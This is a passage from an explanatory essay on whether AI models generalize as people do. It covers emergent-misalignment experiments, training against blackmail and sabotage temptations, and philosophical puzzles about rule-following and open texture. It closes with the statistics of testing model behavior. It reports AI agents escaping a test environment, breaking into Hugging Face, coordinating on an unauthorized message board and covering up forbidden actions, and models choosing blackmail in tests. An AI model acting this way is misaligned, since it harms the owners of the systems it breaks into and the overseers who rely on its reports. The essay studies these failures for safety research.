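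A single rate can also hide what kind of misconduct a model has learned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and tested them for eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions on the subject of the training, since a model trained to give bad medical advice hasn't generalized very far if it just gives more of it. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in how they misbehaved.

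### An inference about character

Nadaf describes two explanations for why such narrow training changes behavior elsewhere. According to the persona selection model, the language model treats the insecure code as evidence of an untrustworthy writer and takes on that character everywhere. The other explanation is that the changes that help the model write insecure code also happen to affect unrelated behavior, without any inference about character.

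Wang and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, to compare that activity before and after the bad training. One part, which they call the "toxic persona," was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned copies behave better. Mentions of a "bad boy" persona also appeared in the reasoning of a version of o3-mini rewarded for writing insecure code.

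Nadaf looked for a similar character in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad training. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions for recklessness. Blocking these directions throughout the bad training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the recklessness directions to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

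This is strong evidence that the trait plays a causal role in this one model, but weaker evidence that the model infers the trait from the writer's intentions. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment didn't separate learning that behavior from generalizing it. Nadaf's copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the security-course version. If the model had inferred the trait from the writer's intentions, the course version should have produced fewer misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training can predict how well aligned its answer will be afterward, so the spread depends partly on what the model was like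 before that training.

If the inference explanation is right, the model generalizes as a human reader would, because most people would also distrust someone who secretly planted security flaws. But a reader who distrusts a writer doesn't start behaving like the writer. A programmer paid to produce 6,000 insecure programs might become cynical, but would be unlikely to start telling strangers to electrocute themselves. So the model's idea of a bad character may be quite human, but training makes the model act like that character in a way that people wouldn't. The reversal was just as unlike human behavior, since about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

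Other results don't fit even the inferences a reader would make about a writer's character. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and worked on the original emergent misalignment experiment, points to a later finding that one model can pass traits to another through data containing only simple numbers. A person couldn't infer anything about the writer's character from such numbers. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which training on aesthetic preferences caused misalignment. They consider the explanation of emergent misalignment unsettled because researchers have tested the rival accounts on different models and data.

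### Advice that carried over

Training on narrow examples of good conduct may generalize, as training on narrow examples of bad conduct can. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional scenarios that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values worked much better.

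In the new examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The AI had no tools and wasn't in any trouble itself.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
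| Advising users on dilemmas | 3 million | Close to zero |

The last two kinds of training look equally good in the table, but their results differed on a separate automated audit of other kinds of misbehavior. Training on temptations like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehavior on the audit, whereas the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. After direct training on such temptations, a low rate of misbehavior on the tests may therefore not mean that the model behaves well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had this kind of training, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

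Training on examples of advice wasn't enough by itself. Claude had rewritten each example's answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely lower than without the training. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons in the answers matter more than the actions. This result supports that view, though the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways.

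Documents can also supply reasons. In another experiment, a large set of documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that received identical training in good conduct but developed different values, because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. As with the clerk's refund log, the examples of good conduct fit more than one rule, and the documents helped determine which one the models followed.

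The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against the worry that such training erodes good character. But that training rewarded harmless behavior, whereas Pachocki is concerned about rewards for reaching very hard goals. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

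Rewarding good traits can also improve behavior in unfamiliar situations. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded qualities such as truthfulness and accepting correction. The training improved one open model's behavior on tests from other domains and made it harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. Results with other models were much weaker, possibly because the training data weren't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

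Training in good conduct can carry over to very different situations, but not reliably. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's judgment rather than a measured rate, but it comes from a team that investigates such failures at the company with some of the most encouraging results. The update also says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

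### One boundary kept, others crossed

A serious failure of this kind occurred in 2026. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, an agent powered by OpenAI models escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents took part, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents coordinating for several days through an unauthorized message board.

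Pachocki reports that the agents consistently kept to a boundary against social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). But they took other actions outside their task that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. He uses the incident to illustrate how much trained conduct depends on the situations covered in training.

One explanation is that the agents had learned "don't manipulate people" rather than a broader rule such as "don't enter systems without permission." Tricking an employee out of a password breaks both rules, so many training examples could be consistent with either one. Another explanation is that the agents knew the broader rule and found reasons to set it aside because their goal was hard. The incident alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It also isn't enough to tell how reliably the agents would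 avoid manipulating people, since an agent has less reason to manipulate anyone when it can reach its goal another way.

The problem has appeared in Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Some observers thought the agents behaved much like people. Gizmodo called their group behavior "eerily human" and compared it to groupthink and peer pressure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke of successive "AI civilisations." Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, was more skeptical and called this a clever way to attract attention. The comparison is plausible because the models learned from countless accounts of human groups, but nobody seems to have tested it by putting a group of people in a similar position. Terms such as "peer pressure" describe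 what the agents' messages looked like, but those messages could have a different cause than similar messages between people.

### What pressure does to people

People's conduct also changes under pressure, often more than they expect. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan were not clearly more likely to help than the others.

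These students knew the right answer as well as Claude did in the blackmail test. Claude's later training worked better than theirs in one respect, because advising other people changed Claude's own behavior. The comparison is rough, since the students prepared one talk and Claude trained on thousands of examples.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s show how badly people can predict conduct from stated values. An experimenter told each of 40 men to give another person what the men believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Yale students who heard the plan expected about 1% to continue to the highest level, but 26 of the 40 did. Most showed signs of great distress, so they hadn't stopped caring about the victim. They went one small step further at a time while someone in authority told them to continue.

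Power without oversight has a similar effect. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In some villages, he arranged for the chance of a government audit to rise from 4% to 100%, and told the officials in advance. Officials in every village presumably knew that stealing was wrong, but the share of spending that went missing fell by about eight percentage points in the villages where an audit was certain.

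Much of the misconduct in this section therefore resembles human misconduct. People also excuse a wrong because a goal seems important, go along with a group, or keep one rule while breaking another with the same purpose, like a burglar who is proud of never having cheated anyone out of their savings. Making a model more humanlike wouldn't necessarily prevent such failures and might even cause them. Audits and limits on access should help, as they do with people, although an agent that can break into other systems may also be able to get around the limits.

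Failures look inhuman when a model's conduct changes for reasons that wouldn't affect a person's. Claude became much more willing to sabotage research when it was given a new name, and GPT-4o gave advice on bank robbery after being trained on bad advice about cars. Experience with people doesn't help much in predicting such changes. A manager who wanted to know whether an employee would commit blackmail might check how they behave when their job is at risk, but wouldn't think to check what they had recently read about car maintenance.

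## Whether "what a human would do" is a definite target

Hardly anyone would sabotage research because someone called them by a different name, so a model that does this is clearly not behaving like a person. On other new inputs, people disagree with each other, change their minds or have no response at all, so it is less clear what a humanlike model should do.

### Which people?

When people are asked which two of shampoo, hair and beard belong together, some choose hair and beard because they are the same kind of thing, and others choose hair and shampoo because people use one on the other. Neither answer is a mistake. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries tend to group by category, while people elsewhere more often group by relationship. On 20 such puzzles, OpenAI's GPT answered most like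 people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

The group also gave GPT questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as trust, religion and family, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, while Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the farthest nations. GPT's answers matched a nation's average answers less closely the more culturally distant that nation was from the United States, with a correlation of −.70 across 49 nations. The same answers could therefore count as humanlike in one comparison and not in another. But cultural variety doesn't explain every difference, because GPT was an outlier from all the nations on two of the statistical dimensions the group examined.

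People within one country disagree too. The Americans who rated Schröder and colleagues' reworded actions disagreed most about freeing rightfully convicted prisoners, so no single rating could represent them all.

### One person, several answers

Even a single person might not give one consistent answer for a model to match. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people on ten occasions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients' relevant features stayed the same but were presented in different orders, and people's answers were unstable. If someone picks the younger patient on seven days out of ten, we could say they have a 70% chance of picking that patient, as long as the changes are random.

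Averaging a person's answers works less well if they change their mind for a reason. Someone may think that eating meat is fine, reflect on it for a month and decide that it is wrong. Both answers are theirs, but an average would represent neither, so a model of that person has to represent them either before or after the reflection.

The order and wording of arguments can also change what a person concludes. Carlsmith describes an AI that wants a person's guidance but can tell that one way of explaining the question will produce answer A and another will produce answer B. The AI has to choose how to explain the question before it can find out what the person "would say."

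### Plus, quus and giant cats

Goodman's puzzle about green and grue is about which rule the evidence supports. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work, about whether any fact determines which rule a person was following.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic replies that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

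$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits both rules. Kripke says, in a passage that Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that in the past he gave himself "only a finite number of examples." *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the argument to language models, which also learn from a finite sample of uses. The clerk's refund log recorded too little to settle which rule the clerk was following. Kripke's skeptic says that even a complete record of the clerk's life, including the clerk's thoughts, would not settle it.

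Kripke rejects the natural reply that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out two of his objections. One is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly answers 10 when asked for 6 + 5, we can't tell from their disposition alone whether they are adding badly or correctly following some other rule. The other is that a person's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. Kripke thinks there is no definite answer to what you would say if your brain had enough extra matter to handle them, because you might go insane or follow a rule like quus.

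The objection about mistakes applies to a model that has to use "honest" as people mean it, even in cases where people misapply it, but not to a model that only has to respond as people would, because that model should copy the mistakes too. The objection about finite dispositions applies to both models. It matters little in arithmetic, where mathematicians can define the sum of two enormous numbers without asking what anyone would say, but "honest" has no comparable definition.

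Even if we set the skeptic aside, past use of an ordinary word can also fail to settle whether it applies to a new case. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote a 1945 example from Friedrich Waismann. You see a cat next door, and later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't decide whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann called this feature of concepts open texture. He distinguished it from vagueness, which more precise rules can remove. We can agree that a man is tall if he is at least 1.835 meters, but we can't write rules for possibilities that nobody has thought of.

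"Mother" was clear enough in ordinary use until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. A community can stipulate which woman is the mother, use the old word in more than one way, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother." A model trained on text from before the change could at best have predicted what people would decide, because they had not yet made a decision it could copy.

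Some cases that look open may just reflect ignorance. Waismann also imagined a metal that passed every test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Scientists now define gold by its atomic number, which would probably settle whether this metal is gold. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating what a word means from what we know about the thing.

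Courts regularly face open cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but its wording leaves room for dispute about bicycles, roller skates and strollers (*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, 2024). According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a judge in a disputed case has to make "a fresh choice between open alternatives," guided by social aims. The decision then helps settle later cases. Until the judge rules on strollers, a model can't be wrong about what past use of the law requires, but it can be wrong about how the judge will rule. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models' judgments about whether a legal term covers a case correlate somewhat with people's, but that the models sometimes give implausible answers.

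### Choices no person has faced

An AI far more capable than people would face choices that no person is disposed to make one way or another. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing someone is clearly manipulative, but people already disagree about whether emotional rhetoric is. Suppose an AI can predict how a person will respond to almost anything it says, and is considering an exchange that involves a million bots and a data structure too complicated to explain to anyone. Whether a person in its position would consider this manipulative may have no definite answer.

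No person has been in that position, and we can't put one there without changing them. Someone intelligent enough to understand the exchange would be like Kripke's person with the enlarged brain, and two ways of enlarging the same person's brain might lead to different answers. The AI may also be unable to ask people as they are now, because they couldn't understand the question, there isn't time, or the way it asks would influence their answer.

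### Learning from agreement

One reply to these difficulties is that people agree about most new cases. Nearly everyone would answer 125 and would keep a new model of car out of the park. The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf relies on this agreement, since it lets us say that someone means plus if their answers match ours in enough cases. A model could learn a great deal from such agreement, which was high in *CogGym* even though many of its questions have no correct answer.

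But agreement on past cases doesn't decide a case that the community has never considered. The philosopher Crispin Wright (1984) argues that if a lone speaker's use can't establish an objective meaning, ultimately a community's use can't either. Two random halves of one sample can also agree with each other but disagree with people in another country.

An AI that searches hard could look for the disputed cases. Yudkowsky has argued that nobody could even build an AI that maximizes paperclips as we understand them, because it would end up making borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. Telling it to ask us wouldn't help, since "ask" and "us" have borderline cases too. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand as much searching as a particular AI will do. This is a good reason not to demand perfect concepts, but it makes the safety of a humanlike concept depend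 on the AI's power. For example, the concept of "manipulation" might be clear enough for today's assistants but far too vague for more powerful ones.

### Aiming for a range

The target could also include disagreement, so that a model has to match the whole range of people's answers, as in *SimBench*. This works well for predicting a survey, but someone still has to choose the population. Suppose that 80% of people approve of a policy in a country of 100 million and 30% approve in a country of 300 million. If both countries count equally, average approval is 55%. If every person counts equally, it is 42.5%. A model that follows the majority would support the policy under the first weighting and oppose it under the second.

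A distribution of human responses is also a poor guide to action. Only one patient can get the kidney, and an AI that chose at random in proportion to people's opinions would be holding a lottery, even though few of those people favored one. An AI that sampled its actions this way would also steal from the unaudited account as often as people would.

The AI could instead act only when nearly everyone would accept the action, and otherwise hold back or ask. This resembles the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, except that the AI holds back when people disagree rather than when it is uncertain what one person would do. This approach suits cases where waiting is harmless, but in the kidney example, refusing to choose may mean that neither patient gets the kidney.

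### Aiming for the way people extend concepts

Carlsmith proposes aiming for the way people work out their answers rather than the answers themselves. Philosophers do this deliberately. They might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, test the definition on strange cases, and revise either the definition or their judgment of a case until the two fit, a result called reflective equilibrium. An AI that reasoned about manipulation this way could reach a conclusion about the million bots even though no person had reached one.

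He calls such reasoning humanlike rather than correct because there may be no single correct way to do it. People who start from the same values might extend them differently and disagree about, for example, whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. They may still care that an AI extends those values the way they would, even if they can't say exactly what that way is. Teaching this to an AI could be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching math.

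The AI would need both the ability and the disposition to reason this way. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability, and Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* says superintelligence might be philosophically competent by default. The disposition is harder to ensure, since an AI could know exactly how people would extend a concept and still extend it differently. Developers would also struggle to check the AI's reasoning, because later events never show whether an ethical argument was right, as they do for a forecast. Carlsmith suggests training on examples of people extending a concept during real decisions, and letting AIs reflect on their values in a contained setting to see what they conclude.

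An AI's way of extending concepts to new cases wouldn't have to be exactly human. Carlsmith thinks an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a near match for honesty, and extends it by "schmilosophy", a near match for human philosophy, might still be honest in the cases that matter. It doesn't take subtle philosophy to see that lying about its motives or killing everyone is forbidden. He expects the standard to be higher for subtle questions with enormous stakes, and would leave many of these until safe AIs can help with them. The question of what counts as manipulation can't wait, because those same AIs could manipulate the people they are helping.

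The computer scientist Wei Dai objected in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that people's ways of doing philosophy conflict, even within one tradition. Developers would apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone or have AIs reproduce the whole range, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection, comparing "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned with, but he doesn't try to answer either question. In another discussion, Dai says that a solution seems to require a way of reflecting so convincing that everyone eventually agrees with it. He adds that people adopt moral views partly to gain status, so an AI that faithfully copied how people form their values might also copy this status-seeking.

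Kripke's puzzle also applies to methods. If you explain "plus" as counting two heaps of marbles together, the skeptic can ask what you meant by "count." People have used reflective equilibrium only on cases they can understand, and several methods could give the same answers in all of those cases but different answers about the million bots. So Carlsmith's proposal gives an AI a target where there is no human answer, but the target is definite only if different people would reach roughly the same conclusions on reflection, and nobody knows how often they would.

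### Where the target is clear

How strange an input is doesn't determine how definite the human response is.

| New input | Example | What people would do |
|---|---|---|
| New item of a familiar kind | 68 + 57 | Clear |
| New power, plain wrong | An AI lies to its operators about having copied itself | Clear in what people would condemn, less so in what they would do |
| Conflict between familiar values | Two patients, one kidney | A spread that depends on the population, the day and the amount of reflection |
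| Things that always went together come apart | Egg donor, birth mother and adoptive mother | Vague until a community decides |
| New power, subtle question | Influence through a million bots | Missing, unless people's ways of reasoning would converge |

People can't copy themselves, yet few would have trouble judging the lie in the second row. This supports Carlsmith's view that preventing the most obvious disasters doesn't require settling what people would say about every strange case. Some questions also matter less for the same reason they are open. If you value life and find a self-copying pattern in a computer program, you may not be able to say whether it is alive, but it probably lacks much of what made you value life. The question of what counts as manipulation is worrying because it is both open and important.

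### When people reason badly

Sometimes it's clear how people would respond, but we don't want an AI to copy them. Most of the men in Milgram's experiment continued to the highest shock, so a humanlike AI would probably have continued too. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, argue that AI should complement people instead of replicating them, and that researchers should study where human moral intelligence fails. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, say it isn't obvious that human preferences are the right target. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, measured how close five models' answers to the World Values Survey were to Western values, and also checked whether the answers conflicted with human rights principles. A model could match some population's answers more closely by endorsing a view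 that violates someone's rights.

To say that people reason badly, we need a standard other than what they do. Arithmetic has one, so a calculator shouldn't copy human errors. In ethics, the usual standard is what people would endorse after thinking it over. Most people who hear about Milgram's experiment think that the men should have stopped. In this case, people's first responses under pressure clearly differ from their considered judgment, and we can train an AI on the judgment. When considered judgments also conflict with each other, as they may about the pigs, we can't call one side's reasoning bad without taking a side ourselves.

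How much human error a model should copy also depends on what it is used for. The health department needs a model that reproduces people's misunderstandings, but a patient who asks whether the vaccine is safe with their other medicines needs a correct answer.

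## What evidence would show that a model generalizes as people do

The health department could check a model's predictions about its two messages by showing both to a few hundred people. But an accurate prediction for one pair of messages is weak evidence that the model will be right about the next unfamiliar question. A sound test of whether a model generalizes as people do needs several parts, and few published comparisons have all of them.

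### Designing the test

Testers should first state what kind of novelty they mean and which inputs are novel in that way. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, began with a game in which two players each request an amount of money, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. They varied the amounts, the bonus and other rules to define a family of 883,320 games, and 4,500 people played 1,500 of them, chosen at random. Random sampling let them estimate, with a known margin of error, how well a model predicts people across the whole family. The estimate would hold even if a few of the games had appeared in the model's training data, but it doesn't cover games outside the family.

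The items should also be new, since a model's training data may include people's answers to old ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which compared their predictions on novel scenarios.

Testers then need to fix the model's predictions, and the rules for judging them, before they see people's answers. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the model's instructions until its answers match people's. For example, Manning and Horton note that telling a model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might perfectly reproduce how people share $20, but makes no sense for sharing $5. Their own instructions told copies of GPT-4o to think about the other player's reasoning to different depths. They settled on those instructions months before they created the family of games. In the average game, the instructions raised the probability that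 GPT-4o gave to people's actual moves by a factor of about 1.5.

A study based on a Baltimore survey comes closest to meeting all these conditions with ordinary questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, along with their answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions from the 2026 survey as each of those people might. The researchers registered its answers and their planned analysis before the survey went out to a new sample, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have memorized the answers that 1,161 residents later gave.

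The survey had asked ten of the 22 questions in 2024, so those may not have been new to the model. When Bafna and colleagues left them out, the correlation between the model's and people's rankings of the questions by average answer rose from 0.71 to 0.80, so memory of the earlier survey can't explain the result.

People and models should answer the same items in comparable conditions. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher when it could remember its earlier reasoning, as people can.

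Testers should also compare errors and the spread of answers, because averages can hide large differences. In Baltimore, 85% of the simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. All the simulated residents said they never cycled. The model predicted that 4% of people would know nothing about a neighborhood called Homeland, but 56% of real residents said they knew nothing about it. The distribution of simulated answers clearly differed from that of real answers on 20 of the 22 questions.

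Small errors can greatly distort results if they follow a pattern. Suppose a model slightly overestimates how much one party's voters give to charity and slightly underestimates the other's. Its overall average could be right while the difference between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis based on its labels was off by roughly 30%.

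Finally, testers should repeat the comparison across models and training runs. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of what happens when questions come with irrelevant text, found that overall accuracy could stay stable while many individual answers changed, and that the questions affected in one model were almost unrelated to those affected in another. Separate training runs matter because, as with the hundred copies of BERT, chance can decide which rule a network learns. Bafna and colleagues used one model family and one prompt, so their result may not carry over to other models.

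### How much agreement to expect

A correlation of 0.71 is hard to interpret by itself, because even a perfect model wouldn't correlate perfectly with a limited sample of people. Bafna and colleagues therefore split the 2026 respondents into two random halves, ranked the questions separately in each half and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 1,000 times and also compared the model with one half at a time.

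| What the questions are ranked by | Half of the people with the other half | Model with half of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Spread of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

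The model's correlation of 0.71 for average answers falls well short of the 0.98 that about 580 other residents would achieve. Its 0.51 for employment is a better result, though lower, because the other half of the people reached only 0.55. The survey included just 51 unemployed people, so each half had about 25 of them and their averages were noisy. On politics, the two halves agreed so little that we can't learn much about the model from this test.

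A model can match the other half of the people and still be imperfect, because that half is a noisy sample too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses a standard result from test theory, that a measurement's correlation with the true value is the square root of its reliability. A perfect prediction of the employment differences would therefore correlate with half of the people at about √0.55, or 0.74, so a correlation of 0.51 leaves room for improvement.

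The same paper extends the rule to a model whose training runs disagree:

$$r_{\text{max}} \approx \sqrt{r_{\text{human}} \times r_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{human}}$ is the reliability of people's averages and $r_{\text{model}}$ is the agreement between separately trained copies of the model. If these are 0.9 and 0.4, we shouldn't expect a copy to correlate with people at more than about 0.6. A low correlation could then come from chance differences between training runs as well as a consistent difference between the model and people.

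Predicting the average of many people is also a different goal from imitating one person. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) describes 80 trained raters who judged the fluency of language learners. A perfect model could correlate with the raters' consensus at about 0.99, but a single rater's correlation with it was 0.62. A model that scored 0.9 would predict the consensus very well, but it would agree with the consensus much more closely than a single rater does. The health department needs the group average, whereas a model meant to stand in for one person should be about as far from the average as individual people are.

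### What a clean record rules out

For safety, testers often care less about average agreement than about whether a model ever does something terrible. Suppose it has 3,000 independent opportunities to misbehave and never does. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the usual solution, which is to find the failure rate $p$ that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

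$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. The earlier example of a million dangerous inputs required a rate of about one in 100 million, and testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure to bring the bound that low.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 300 scenarios and reword each one ten times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, they have only 300 trials and a bound of 1% on the failure rate. Testers also have to notice failures, and some, such as a model making secret copies, would be easy to miss. When researchers report that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they looked.

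Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Asking only once can also mislead, since Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

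Random trials can also miss failures that a thorough search would find. If one input in 100,000 triggers a failure, 3,000 random trials have a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker searching for such inputs, or an AI comparing many plans, may still find one.

Developers can't run trials of the highest-stakes cases, such as a real chance to seize power. The 3/n rule can't bound the failure rate in these cases, however many failure-free trials developers collect elsewhere.

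### How people judge what a model can do

Most people try a model on a few questions, without any formal test, and then decide what else to trust it with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments of this kind, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as math, law and moral reasoning. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

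For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT to predict when people would, and used it to estimate what people would expect from eight models. They scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well those expectations matched the models' performance.

When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best. It scored 0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, one of the smallest models. Vafa and colleagues also considered a user who would rely on a model only when at least 99% sure its answer was right, which amounts to counting wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones. Under that weighting, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379.

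This is probably because larger models give more correct answers, and each correct answer raises people's expectations on related questions, including some that the model will get wrong. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly calculated how much of an increase in income people would spend, but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of who was playing where in one soccer problem but not in another with almost the same wording. In each pair, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

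But the high-stakes differences are small and rest on BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The scores imply that people would have given every model slightly more than a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. So there is good evidence that people were overconfident about these models, but weaker evidence that their overconfidence grew with model size. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

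People seem to make these mistakes because they treat a model like a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants in a study by Vafa and colleagues could use performance on one task to predict performance on another fairly well for a person, but poorly for a language model. It also cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks that are hard for people would be hard for a model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

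This suggests another test. If a model's abilities generalize as a person's do, people who have seen some of its answers should predict the rest about as well as they would another person's. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with the leading models of 2026. The test would also have to cover conduct, because someone might predict a model's arithmetic perfectly and still not foresee that it would blackmail someone.

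### The cost of checking every new use

Suppose a model gives a surprising answer to a moral scenario that nobody has tested on people. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers can't tell whether they have learned something about people or found a case where the model doesn't respond as people would. They have to ask people to find out, and if every new use of the model needs its own human study, the model no longer saves the cost of running one.

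An unsurprising answer is a little more useful. Harding and colleagues say that if a model approves of controlled forest burns, this is slight reassurance that some people would too. But they add that moral opinions change, sometimes quickly, so even a successful check can go out of date.

Researchers can keep some of the savings from simulation by combining a small human sample with a large simulated one. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of 10,000 simulated residents would accept the vaccine. The department also asks 200 real people. The model predicted that 68% of them would accept, but only 60% do. The department can subtract this 8-point error from 70% and estimate that 62% of all residents would accept. Hullman and colleagues explain that corrections like this avoid systematic bias even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the small sample represents the whole population.

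Adding simulated data to human data has produced only modest gains so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate a model's errors would be just as happy using those data alone.

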